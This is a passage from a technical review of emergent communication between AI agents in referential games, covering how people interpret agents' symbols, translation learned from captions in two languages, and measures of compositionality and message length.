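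4. They replaced each symbol with its English label and posted the pairs on CrowdFlower, a platform that paid people for small online tasks.
5. Participants saw the two images and the word, and chose the image that seemed more related to it. Each pair received ten ratings.

The speaker rarely had a suitable word. The human descriptions contained at least one of the 100 labels in only 25 of the 298 pairs (8%). Many regions in the collection show sky, ground, rock or grass, whereas the labels name objects such as dolphins and fences. The 8% probably understates how often a label fitted, because about nine in ten of the described objects have only one description and people vary in their choice of words. Kazemzadeh and colleagues found, for instance, that players often called a street a "road" and sometimes "ground".

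Participants nevertheless chose the right image 68% of the time. With almost 3,000 ratings, this is very unlikely to be luck, and the result remained highly significant after the researchers accounted for differences between participants and between words. In one pair, the speaker sent "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten participants chose correctly. In another, it sent "fence" for a patch of land, and eight of the ten did.

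Using only games that the trained listener had won could have inflated the score, but the agents won nearly all their games, so this probably excluded very few. Using the same number of pairs for each symbol may matter more. Symbols that the speaker rarely used counted as much as those it used constantly, so 68% is an average over the vocabulary, and people might have done better or worse in a run of ordinary games.

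The task also made it easier to score well. Participants had to choose even if the word meant nothing to them, and a blind guess would be right half the time. If they understood some messages and guessed blindly on the rest, a score of 68% corresponds to understanding 36% of them. The word also only had to suit the target better than one randomly drawn alternative. "Dolphin" would help much less in choosing between several pictures of the sea.

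### How much a message told people

Accuracy can be converted into bits, the unit of information. A listener who starts with two equally likely images and always picks the right one receives one bit per message. If the listener is right with probability *p*, whichever image is the target, the message carries

*I* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.68, this gives 1 − 0.378 − 0.526, or about 0.1 bit, compared with zero for guessing (*p* = 0.5). By this rough estimate, people received a tenth of the information that the trained listener got from the same symbols.

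Like the 68%, this figure doesn't account for differences between pairs. Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013), in *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication*, identify the same weakness in accuracy scores for devices that let paralysed people choose from a set of options. Using a single score means assuming that every option is equally easy to get right.

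The pairs in the survey clearly differed. Taken at face value, ten correct ratings out of ten for "dolphin" would mean one bit, and eight out of ten for "fence" would mean 0.28 bits, although ten ratings are too few to give a precise estimate for any one pair. Both pairs were above the average, so others must have been below it.

Very different patterns could produce the same 68%. People might understand 36% of the pairs perfectly, guess the rest and know which was which. They would then receive an average of 0.36 bits, more than three times the estimate above, and could act on the clear messages and ask about the others. It would be worse if everyone chose correctly in 68% of the pairs and wrongly in the other 32%, because people would then be confidently misled by almost a third of the messages, with no way of telling which. Lazaridou and colleagues do not report how the ratings were spread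 across the pairs, so we can't tell from the average whether the speaker is often vague or sometimes misleading.

### Dolphins for the sea

Lazaridou and colleagues call the link between "dolphin" and the sea "metonymic". Metonymy is using one thing's name for something associated with it, as when "the crown" means the monarchy. They point out that such shifts of meaning are a core feature of natural language, and they found the result encouraging. They argue that if both people and agents are this flexible, a "noisy but shared common ground" might be enough to establish basic communication.

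The survey supports half of this. People were flexible enough to connect a dolphin with the sea, but the speaker did not have to adapt to them. Its own listener had learned what "dolphin" meant over thousands of rewarded games, whereas the participants had one word and could not ask questions. The survey did not allow replies, so it could not test whether the participants and the speaker could have built on these loose associations.

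The speaker may not have learned its associations from the game, either. Photographs of dolphins usually contain a lot of water, and photographs of fences often contain grass. An ordinary image classifier that had to describe the sea with one of 100 object names might well choose "dolphin" too. If so, the associations would come from the naming task, and the game would have contributed little. The word would still be just as useful to people, whose own associations also come from seeing dolphins in water.

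To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to show people the words chosen by a classifier that had never played the game, but they did not. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) made a similar comparison with captions instead of labels. People picked the right image 69–71% of the time with speakers trained on both captioning and the game, and 77–78% of the time with a captioning model that had never played.

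## How does translation arise from captions in two languages?

A label can teach an agent only the name of an object. *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2018) instead used whole captions, in a different human language for each of its two agents. By playing a referential game, each agent learned to interpret the other's language and translate it roughly into its own, without training on sentences paired with their translations.

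### The game in two languages

Suppose one agent learns English and the other Japanese. The researchers split a collection of captioned photographs in half, then discarded the Japanese captions from one half and the English captions from the other. No photograph in the training data therefore had captions in both languages. A round with the English half goes like this:

1. A program draws a photograph and its English caption.
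2. The English agent, as speaker, receives the photograph and produces an English sentence about it.
3. The program draws a second photograph as a distractor and shuffles the two.
4. The Japanese agent, as listener, receives the sentence and both photographs, and picks one.

The agents swap roles for the Japanese half. Using more distractors sped up learning at first but did not improve the final translations.

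Unlike the speaker in the label study, this speaker never sees the distractor, so it can't choose its words by comparing the two images. Lee and colleagues call the communication bidirectional in the sense that both agents speak. A listener cannot answer a message or ask about it, so the game provides no interactive grounding.

Each agent has three parts:

- An image encoder receives a photograph as 2,048 numbers from a pretrained vision network and converts them into a list of 1,024 numbers, or vector.
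- A speaker module turns such a vector into a sentence in the agent's own language. It calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary, draws one, and repeats this until the sentence is complete.
- A foreign-language encoder reads a sentence in the other agent's language and converts it into a vector of the same size as an image's.

### Two losses

The speaker learns to reproduce human captions. Its loss, which training tries to reduce, is

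*J*ₛₚₖ = −(1/N) Σ₍ᵢ,ₘ₎ Σₜ log *p*(*m*ₜ | *m*₁ … *m*ₜ₋₁, *i*)

Here N is the number of training examples, *i* is an image, *m* is its human caption and *m*ₜ is the caption's *t*-th word. If a caption begins "a dog" and the speaker gives "a" probability 0.5 and then "dog" probability 0.2, these two words add 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30 to the sum. An ordinary captioning system learns the same way.

The listener compares the vector of the message with the vector of each image. Let *d*ₖ² be the mean squared difference between the message's vector and that of image *k*. The listener gives the image a score of 1/*d*ₖ² and converts the scores into probabilities:

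*p*(*k*) = exp(1/*d*ₖ²) / Σⱼ exp(1/*d*ⱼ²)

*J*ₗₛₙ = −(1/N) Σ log *p*(target)

Suppose the squared difference is 0.5 for the target and 2 for the distractor. The scores are then 2 and 0.5, and the target gets a probability of 82%. If both differences halve, to 0.25 and 1, the probability rises to 95%, even though the target's difference is still a quarter of the distractor's. The loss therefore trains the listener to place a sentence close to its image, not just closer to it than to the distractor. This matters for translation because the agent later uses the sentence's vector as if it were an image's.

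Lee and colleagues also tried the plain squared difference and a ranking loss, which compares only the directions of the vectors. Both produced worse translations.

The total loss is the sum of *J*ₛₚₖ and *J*ₗₛₙ for both languages. The listener learns only from *J*ₗₛₙ, while the speaker learns from both losses. The straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator passes the listener's error back to the speaker through the words. The label study also used multi-task training, but it alternated between losses at random instead of applying both at every step. In both studies, the listener learns the speaker's words only from the game.

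### Describing a sentence as if it were an image

An agent translates by feeding a foreign sentence into its speaker module. For an English agent that has played with a German one, this can be written as

translation = *S*ₑₙ(*E*₉ₑᵣ(*m*))

where *E*₉ₑᵣ is its German encoder and *S*ₑₙ its English speaker module. No step of the training asks for this combination.

One of the German captions that Lee and colleagues tested describes a dog jumping into the air on a meadow in front of a white fence. The English agent processes it as follows:

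1. Its German encoder reads the caption and produces a vector. The agent receives no photograph.
2. In the game, the encoder has learned to place German sentences close to the images they describe, so this vector should lie among those of photographs of dogs on grass.
3. The speaker module receives the vector in place of an image's and writes a caption for it.

The result was "two dogs playing with a ball in the grass". That would be a good caption for a similar photograph, but it is a poor translation. It adds a dog and a ball, and leaves out the jump and the fence. Lee and colleagues give the number of dogs as an example of the details the model seems to capture, but both the German caption and the human English caption printed beside it mention only one dog.

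### Why an agent needs a single image encoder

This route depends on the agent using the same image encoder for speaking and listening. When researchers trained English and Japanese agents with separate image encoders for the two tasks, the agents played the game just as well as those with a shared encoder, but their translations were much worse.

The reason resembles the relabelling problem. Let Q be any rotation of the space in which the listener compares sentences and images. Rotating both vectors leaves the distance between them unchanged:

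‖Q*E*(*m*) − Q*E*(*i*)‖² = ‖*E*(*m*) − *E*(*i*)‖²

The listener therefore makes the same choices regardless of how its space is oriented. If the speaker module learns from a different encoder, training does not align the two spaces, and the speaker module may be unable to use a sentence's vector. A shared encoder prevents this because the speaker module learns to write captions from the same vectors that the listener uses.

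An agent with two encoders can pick the right photograph from a Japanese sentence but can't restate the sentence in English, and the game score would not reveal this problem. For their sentence models, Lee and colleagues instead ended training when translations of a validation set stopped improving. They therefore used some sentences paired across languages to decide when to stop and to tune some settings, but not to train the agents directly.

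### Translating single words

The researchers first tested a simpler version in which each message was one word. They used a collection of image search results for 500 common concepts in English, Spanish, German, French, Italian and Dutch, with up to 20 images per concept and language. The six languages make 15 pairs, or 30 translation directions.

To translate a word, an agent ranks the words of its own language. Precision at *k* is the share of words whose correct translation is among the top *k*. The best comparison method, which needs no game, scores a pair of words using their image search results. For each image of the first word, it finds the most similar image of the second, then averages these similarities.

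| Method | Precision at 1 | Precision at 5 | Precision at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best image comparison | 53.0% | 68.3% | 78.4% |
| Agents trained on the game | 56.4% | 70.4% | 79.2% |

The agents' advantage at the top rank is about 17 words out of 500. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that communication helps to match concepts between languages, and report that translation improved along with success in the game for all 15 pairs. But the comparison methods use the vision network's features unchanged, while the agents also learned from the labelled images, so the advantage might come from that training rather than the game. A fairer comparison would use a model that learned from the same images without a partner. The researchers included such a model only in their experiments with sentences.

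### How BLEU scores a translation

Those experiments use BLEU, an automatic measure that Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It counts how many of a translation's word sequences also occur in a translation written by a person, called the reference:

BLEU = B × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ is the share of single words in the translations that match the reference, *p*₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. A sequence cannot count as a match more often than it occurs in the reference. B penalises translations that are too short. It is 1 if the translations are at least as long as the references, and otherwise e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the references and *c* is the length of the translations. Researchers usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set and multiply it by 100.

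If the reference is "a dog runs after a ball" and the translation is "a dog runs after the ball", five of the translation's six single words match, as do three of its five word pairs, two of its four triples and one of its three sequences of four. The product of these four fractions is 1/12, and its fourth root is 0.54, so one harmless change of wording lowers the score from 100 to 54.

BLEU also depends on the reference translations. Having several for each sentence raises the scores, because a match with any of them counts. Scores are therefore comparable only on the same test set with the same processing.

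### A model with no partner

The main comparison is with a system that learns from the same kind of data but does not communicate. Nakayama and Nishida (2016) proposed it in *Zero-resource Machine Translation by Multimodal Encoder-decoder Network with Multimedia Pivot* as the first way to translate through images without parallel text (sentences paired with their translations).

Their two-way model has an image encoder, an encoder for the source language and a decoder that writes in the target language. The source encoder learns from human captions to place each sentence near its image. For every image *i* with caption *d*, and for other captions *d*′ that belong to different images, it minimises

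Σ max{0, α − *s*(*i*, *d*) + *s*(*i*, *d*′)}

where *s* is the similarity of two vectors. The loss is zero once the correct caption is more similar to the image than every other caption by a margin of α. The decoder meanwhile learns to caption images in the target language. To translate, the system passes a source sentence through the encoder and then the decoder, exactly as Lee and colleagues' agents do.

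The three-way model adds an encoder for the target language, so the decoder can learn from target-language captions as well as images. Nakayama and Nishida found that it generally did better than the model without this encoder, and did best when the decoder learned from both captions and images.

These models already learn much of what the game requires. Matching a caption to its image is close to the listener's task, except that a person wrote the message. Lee and colleagues' system differs mainly in where the listener's sentences come from and in using the listener's errors to train the speaker.

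### Sentence results

The researchers used three datasets. Two come from Multi30k, which has about 30,000 photographs with captions in English and German. In Task 1, each photograph has one English caption and a professional German translation of it. In Task 2, each photograph has five captions in each language, which people wrote independently. The third dataset combines about 120,000 photographs from the COCO collection, each with five English captions, with Japanese captions for the same photographs from the STAIR collection.

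They trained several versions of their agents. Some learned their own language while playing. Others started as captioning systems, and the researchers then froze their speaker modules, or the image encoders as well, so that the game could not change them. The table gives BLEU scores, taking the best result in each column where a row covers several models:

| Model | Task 1: En→De | Task 1: De→En | Task 2: En→De | Task 2: De→En | COCO/STAIR: En→Ja | COCO/STAIR: Ja→En |
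|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator trained on captions of similar photographs | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 32.2 | 22.4 |
| Best Nakayama and Nishida model, original loss | 3.3 | 3.9 | 9.9 | 16.0 | 31.0 | 21.3 |
| Best Nakayama and Nishida model, Lee and colleagues' loss | 5.1 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 18.5 | 33.1 | 23.6 |
| Agents that learned their language while playing | 5.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 17.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
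| Pretrained agents, nothing frozen | 5.0 | 6.1 | 13.4 | 17.4 | 33.6 | 23.2 |
| Pretrained agents, speaker module frozen | 6.5 | 7.4 | 14.9 | 19.8 | 33.0 | 23.6 |
| Pretrained agents, speaker module and image encoder frozen | 5.8 | 7.4 | 13.9 | 18.7 | 35.3 | 24.6 |
| Translator trained on parallel text | 17.2 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 38.6 | 28.4 |

The best agents beat the best non-communicating model in every column, by about 1 to 2 BLEU. Lee and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between training runs, so it is hard to say how reliable the smaller differences are.

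The non-communicating scores come from Lee and colleagues' own versions of the models. Nakayama and Nishida's original paper reports higher scores on the Task 1 data, 8.0 into German and 8.4 into English, which would also beat the agents' scores. But they replaced every rare word with the same placeholder, leaving about 2,200 words in each language, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for the agents. The smaller vocabulary makes the task easier, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

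Lee and colleagues' method trails the translator trained on parallel text by about 4 BLEU on COCO and STAIR, up to 5 on Task 2, and 9 to 11 on Task 1. They conclude that it comes closer to ordinary translation as the amount of training data grows. The kind of reference used for scoring may matter at least as much as the amount of data. In Task 1 the reference is a translation of the source sentence, but in Task 2 it is another person's caption for the same photograph, so a model can score well on Task 2 by describing the scene without translating the sentence.

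In one of their Task 2 examples, the German caption describes a man hanging from a rope with pulleys stretched across some water, which sounds like a zip line. The model outputs "a man is parasailing in the ocean". This translation is wrong, but it overlaps with the English reference because the person who wrote that caption also took the activity for parasailing.

### How much the game contributes

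Lee and colleagues argue that communication explains the advantage over Nakayama and Nishida's models. They suggest that their listeners learn from more, and more varied, descriptions because a speaker keeps producing new ones, whereas the other models learn only from the human captions. They also point out that their agents did better with fewer adjustable weights, 73 million compared with 97 million for the three-way models.

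The results support a modest version of this argument. Averaged over the six columns, changing the loss improved the non-communicating models by 2.5 BLEU, and the best agents scored another 1.3 higher. In every column, the best agents had a frozen speaker module. Scores were lower in five of the six columns when the game also trained a pretrained speaker module than when only that module was frozen. This may be because the speakers moved away from human language, a change that three of the same authors studied in a translation game in 2019.

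When the speaker module and the image encoder are both frozen, the speaker is a fixed captioning system, and only the listener's foreign-language encoder changes during the game. This version still beat the best non-communicating model by an average of 0.9 BLEU, about two thirds of the full advantage, and it gave the best results on COCO and STAIR. Varied machine-written captions therefore seem to help, but a researcher could generate them in advance without any game.

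The stronger evidence for communication comes from Multi30k, where agents did up to 1.1 BLEU better when their image encoders could change. Lee and colleagues conclude that it helps to send messages that differ from those of the original captioning system. But the same encoder also processes images for the listener, so some of the gain could come from better listening. Training the encoder for only one of the two roles wouldn't show where the gain comes from, because translation depends on the two roles sharing it.

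A similar game gives clearer support. In *Zero-Resource Neural Machine Translation with Multi-Agent Communication Game*, Chen, Liu and Li (2018) trained a captioner to describe an image in one language and a translator to translate the description into a second. Both agents earn more reward when the translator assigns a higher probability to a human caption of that image in the second language, and neither has to pick an image.

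| Data | Direction | Captioner frozen | Captioner learns from the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPR-TC12 | De→En | 17.6 | 18.6 |
| IAPR-TC12 | En→De | 11.9 | 14.2 |
| Multi30k | De→En | 16.0 | 19.6 |
| Multi30k | En→De | 12.1 | 16.6 |

Although the captioner kept training on human captions during the game, its captions became slightly worse in three of the four cases, while the translations improved in all four. Chen and colleagues suggest that joint training helps because people describe the same image differently in different languages, and the captioner can adjust to this. Their reward also gives the captioner more information than the listener's choice between two photographs would, because it depends on every word of a human caption. They used no parallel text, even for validation.

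### More agents or more captions

People learn languages in communities, so Lee and colleagues next trained three agents together, one each for English, German and French. Each agent played with the other two and learned their languages. The researchers used Task 1 of Multi30k, which also had French captions, and smaller networks than before.

The experiments compared two communities with ordinary pairs of agents. In the "fair" community, the agents trained on as many examples as the pairs did. In the "full" community, speakers trained on twice as many captions, although any two partners still had separate sets of photographs.

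| | En→De | De→En | En→Fr | Fr→En | De→Fr | Fr→De | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pair | 3.9 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Fair community | 3.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Full community | 4.8 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 6.5 |

The full community did better than the single pairs in every direction, but the fair community did only about as well as they did. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra captions, as Lee and colleagues partly acknowledge by attributing it to more data in the target language. The community also makes learning more efficient. Training alternated between three pairs of languages, so each pair in the fair community played only about a third of the games, yet it progressed as fast as a single pair that played all of them.

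### Foxes, news and Klingon

The agents learn foreign words from photographs, so they can learn only the meanings that the photographs show. In the word experiments, "galaxy" ended up close to "universe", and the German "Pflanze" (plant) close to "Blatt" (leaf). But most of the search results for the English word "fox" showed a person, and the German agent placed the word nearest to "celebrity", "girl", "hair", "woman" and "bell". The results for the German equivalent, "Fuchs", showed the animal, and the English agent placed it nearest to the German words for kangaroo, lion, deer, donkey and wolf.

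Both agents had learned their data correctly. Their words were grounded in perception, but "fox" did not acquire the meaning an English speaker would expect. The game could not correct the mistake, because a listener that associates "fox" with people will pick the right photograph if the photographs for that word show people.

Captions also limit what an agent can talk about. Lee and colleagues gave the agents German sentences from news articles, with results like these:

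| Subject of the German sentence | English output |
|---|---|
| Snow on the roads in two mountain ranges | "a man is standing on a snow covered mountain" |
| The Dead Sea, where people swim all year | "a man is surfing in the ocean" |
| A baby whom a special forces commando carried to safety | "a baby in a yellow shirt is sleeping" |

Each output is an ordinary caption built around something visible mentioned in the news sentence. This is partly because most words in the news sentences never occurred in the training captions, so the encoder received the same "unknown word" symbol for all of them. A larger vocabulary would not fix this on its own, because the speaker module has learned to write only captions, and a phrase like "all year" has no obvious counterpart in a photograph.

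The researchers wanted a language that nobody on the team knew, an idea they took from the film *Arrival*. They chose Klingon, which a linguist invented for *Star Trek*. No Klingon captions existed, so they used Bing Translator to translate 15,000 English captions, then trained an English agent and a Klingon agent on separate sets of photographs.

The agents learned to translate English captions into Klingon, which Lee and colleagues present as evidence that the method can work where "there is no knowledge of the other language". They give only sample translations, which they checked by translating them back into English with Bing. The captions also came from a program that could already translate between the two languages. The experiment does show that the agents don't need to see which sentences correspond, but not how they would handle a language whose speakers notice different things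 in a photograph. The method would also still need those speakers to caption thousands of photographs.

### The two systems compared

| | Lazaridou and colleagues (2017) | Lee and colleagues (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation used | 100 image labels | Captions in two languages, on separate photographs |
| Message | One symbol | One word or a sentence |
| Source of the words | Labels assigned to the speaker's symbols | Captions that the speaker learns to reproduce |
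| What emerges | Wider uses of the labels, such as "dolphin" for the sea | Understanding of the partner's language, and rough translation |
| Does the speaker see the distractor? | Yes | No |
| Did people test it? | Yes, in the listener's place, choosing correctly 68% of the time | No, the researchers scored translations automatically |

### Images in translation since 2018

Methods that learn from large amounts of text soon overtook the translation games. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Neural Machine Translation with Pseudo Visual Pivoting*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2020) used Multi30k to compare several systems that had no parallel text. Chen and colleagues' game scored 16.6 BLEU from English to German, while a model that had learned from millions of unpaired sentences, without images, scored 30.2. Adding images still helped. It raised the scores of Huang and colleagues' own text-based model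 by 2.7 to 3.7 BLEU, and most of this gain remained when the model translated without images.

Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, added a referential game to the training of a pretrained multilingual model, mBART. A version in which the speaker received only an image, much as in Lee and colleagues' game, gave no consistent benefit, slightly improving translation for Chinese but making it almost unusable for Sinhala. When the speaker instead received an English caption to express in the other language, average scores rose for all four languages tested. Nepali had the largest relative gain, but it was only about half a BLEU point.

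By 2026, general vision-language models translated captions far better without any such game. *Improving Visual Sensitivity of LLMs on Multimodal Machine Translation* (Mąka, Andruszkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that one, with no extra training on the task, scored 38.5 BLEU from English to German on a Multi30k test set. Images now serve mainly to settle ambiguous words, such as whether a "bat" is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that images raised BLEU from 31.2 to 35.7 on English sentences that needed an image for translation into Chinese, but not on unambiguous ones. Researchers still use images to connect languages where text is scarce. In *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language*, Pirlogeanu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) used photographs to find the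 spoken Hindi equivalents of written English words without transcripts.

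## In what other ways do emergent protocols differ from natural language?

Lee and colleagues' agents took their words and grammar from human captions. Agents that learn only by playing have to invent both, and their messages can be hard to read even for someone who already knows what some of them mean. The most serious obstacle is that a symbol often has no stable meaning of its own, so a reader can't work out a new message from old ones. Other differences do less harm. For example, agents tend to use their longest messages for the most common things, which is wasteful but wouldn't stop a reader from looking up messages in a dictionary.

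### Questions and answers about 64 objects

An English speaker can understand "purple square" without having heard the phrase before, because the meaning follows from the two words and the way they combine. Linguists call this compositionality. A code with an unrelated message for every object is holistic, and its users have to learn each message separately.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested which kind of code agents develop. Their world had 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. One agent asks and the other answers:

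1. The answerer receives an object, such as a red filled square, which the questioner can't see.
2. The questioner receives a task, such as finding the shape and colour. The answerer doesn't know the task.
3. The questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. They do this twice.
4. The questioner guesses the two values. Both agents earn 1 if the whole guess is right and lose 10 if it is not.

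The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. They ran the game in three versions, each more restrictive than the one before:

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Does the answerer remember the first round? | Training objects | New objects, both values right | New objects, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
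| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

The test was small. The scores for both values match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78, the total that 13 new objects with six tasks each would give.

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together as a code for the whole object. Both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a red filled triangle. The agents had no agreed code for an object they had never discussed.

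In the version with 3 question symbols and 12 answer symbols, the questioner communicated the whole task with its first symbol, and the answerer used its two replies together to pick out one of the 16 possible combinations. The same reply meant different things in different tasks and rounds, and the second reply meant nothing without the first. The code was therefore not compositional, even though the agents had exactly one question symbol for each attribute and one answer symbol for each value.

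Kottur and colleagues finally cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The questioner now used Y to ask about shape, X about colour and Z about style. For the red filled square, it might send Y and receive 2 (square), then send X and receive 4 (red).

These restrictions leave the agents almost no alternative. An answerer without memory gives the same reply to the same question in both rounds, so the questioner has to ask two different questions. The two replies can then distinguish 4 × 4 = 16 cases, exactly the number of shape and colour combinations. Suppose the questioner always uses the same two questions for a given pair of attributes. Three symbols make only three pairs of questions, so each symbol has to be used in two tasks. If Y helps to identify shape and colour, the reply to it can't also depend on style, because all 16 pairs of replies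 are needed for shape and colour. If Y also helps to identify shape and style, the reply can't depend on colour either, so it can depend only on shape.

The experiment therefore shows that researchers can force agents to use a compositional code when they know the attributes in advance and can match the vocabulary to them, but photographs don't come with a list of attributes. Such a code would be much easier for a person to learn. Following every dialogue in the final version would require learning 15 meanings (three questions and four answers to each), compared with at least 64 in the version with code numbers. The symbol for each meaning would still be arbitrary.

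### Measuring compositionality

Most emergent codes are too large to inspect by hand, so researchers score them, usually by topographic similarity, which Brighton and Kirby introduced in 2006. For every pair of objects, researchers calculate how much the objects differ and how much their messages differ. The score is the correlation between these two lists of differences.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, measured the difference between objects by comparing their attributes. For messages they used edit distance, the smallest number of symbols that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. Here are three codes for four objects:

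| Object | Regular code | Scrambled code | Regular code with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | ac | ac | ac |
| Blue square | ad | bd | ed |
| Red circle | bc | bc | bc |
| Red square | bd | ad | fd |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The four objects make six pairs, four that differ in one attribute and two that differ in both. In the regular code, the messages for each pair differ in as many symbols as the objects differ in attributes, so the correlation is 1. The scrambled code swaps the messages for the two squares. The blue circle and the blue square differ in one attribute, but their messages now differ in two symbols. The blue circle and the red square differ in two attributes, but their messages now differ in one symbol.

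In the code with synonyms, "a" and "e" both mean blue, and "b" and "f" both mean red. Anyone with a list of the six words and their meanings could read every message, yet the score is only half that of the regular code. A low score can therefore result from synonyms, which English also has.

Real agents usually fall between the extremes. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) reports that agents tended to use similar messages for similar objects in all its experiments.

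Chaabouni and colleagues used the score to test whether compositional codes help agents describe new combinations. Their listener had to reconstruct every attribute of an object instead of picking it out. Agents trained on a large enough variety of objects described new combinations almost perfectly, which suggests that the small world in Kottur and colleagues' game may partly explain its poor results. But the agents didn't need a compositional code to do this. At least one of three measures of compositionality correlated significantly with success on new combinations in only 4 of 141 settings. In one setting, agents with more than 98% success had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

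Part of the explanation may be how compositionality was measured. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) reviews a later analysis in which Conklin and Smith examined the same game but allowed for different messages with the same meaning. They found that compositional structure does emerge reliably and helps agents generalise. Galke and Raviv conclude that agents and people probably never differed much in this respect.

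A code can have a lot of structure and still be hard to read. Chaabouni and colleagues analysed one successful code with two attributes and three-symbol messages. The listener could identify the first attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol was almost uninformative by itself, but it resolved the cases that the other two left ambiguous. A person could read much of this code using a simple word list but misread the rest. The researchers report difficulty analysing the more entangled codes.

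Topographic similarity also misses some of the rules that human languages use. A purple square is both purple and a square, but a good cook isn't just someone who is good and cooks. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) wrote nine protocols by hand, including some with negation and some in which the meaning depended on context, and scored them with seven measures. Topographic similarity detected only the simplest of the complex rules.

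Tree reconstruction error was the only measure that detected them all. It finds the set of word meanings and the combining rule that best reproduce the messages, then calculates the remaining error. The rules it considers must be limited, because otherwise any code would count as compositional.

Agents' messages seem to have little of the grammatical structure found in natural language. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) analyzed emergent messages with methods for discovering grammar in human text. Messages of up to five symbols had no interesting structure. Longer ones were more regular than random strings but far less structured than even simple human sentences, so grammar would probably be little help in interpreting them.

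### Long words for common things

In human languages, frequent words tend to be short. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf called this the law of abbreviation and attributed it to people's wish to save effort. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) found the reverse in agents. A speaker had to tell a listener which of 1,000 inputs it had received. The most common input came up 13% of the time, a thousand times as often as the rarest. Messages could be up to 30 symbols long, and those for the most frequent inputs were the full 30 symbols long.

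These are the average lengths, weighted by how often each message or word occurs, for an alphabet of 40 symbols:

| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Agents | 29.4 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Agents with a penalty for length | 7.2 |
| The 1,000 most frequent English words | 3.7 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |

To find the cause, the researchers examined networks before training. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages and produced symbols much like someone typing at random. Untrained listeners, however, could tell the agents' long messages apart more easily than English words or the shortest possible code. Long messages therefore made the listener's task easier, and the speaker faced no penalty for sending them. The researchers cite an experiment in which people also preferred longer messages when length took no extra effort.

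They then added a cost for length to the agents' training loss:

*L*′ = *L* + α × |*m*|

Here *L* is the listener's error, |*m*| is the length of the message and α sets the penalty for each symbol. With α at 0.5, the 40 most frequent inputs received messages in order of length, with the shortest going to the most frequent. The penalty also made learning slower and less reliable, and when it was too high the agents never learned to communicate. According to Galke and Raviv, researchers have also restored the law of abbreviation by combining a "lazy" speaker, which is penalized for long messages, with an "impatient" listener, which tries to guess the meaning as early as possible.

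A person could look up a 29-symbol word in a dictionary as well as a three-symbol one, so length alone doesn't obscure a message's meaning. However, the agents often repeated one symbol many times in a row, which would make their messages tedious to read and easy to miscount.

Messages that contain too little information are a bigger problem. In *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts*, Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) found that agents trained with easy distractors did worse when the alternatives became more similar, because the speaker stopped adapting after training. Their remedy lets the speaker test a message on its own listening module and revise it before sending. This would help a human listener only if the revised message also made sense to people.

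### Translating a protocol afterwards

If agents won't develop a readable language, a translator might make it readable later. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried this without any examples of messages paired with English. Their agents played with photographs from COCO and sent messages of six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The researchers collected the messages and trained a translation system in three steps:

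1. The system learns English from a large collection of text.
2. It continues training on the agents' messages, which gives it a shared representation of both languages.
3. It translates messages into English and learns to recover the originals from its own translations, then does the same starting from English captions. It also learns to repair damaged sentences.

The system never learns which caption belongs to which message. But the captions describe the same photographs as the agents' messages, so both cover the same subjects. A system translating a language whose subjects were unknown would not have this advantage.

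The games differed only in how the researchers chose the nine distractors. BLEU compares a translation with five human captions of the photograph and takes the best match. The CLIP score uses a network trained on images and text to measure how well the translation fits the photograph itself.

| Distractors when the target is a giraffe | Success in the game | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each from a different category, none of them giraffes ("inter-category") | 78.4% | 9.2 | 0.191 |
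| Other photographs of giraffes ("category") | 70.5% | 7.4 | 0.180 |
| Any photographs ("random") | 80.2% | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| Other animals ("supercategory") | 77.4% | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| Agents with no training | 13.6% | 0.1 | 0.151 |

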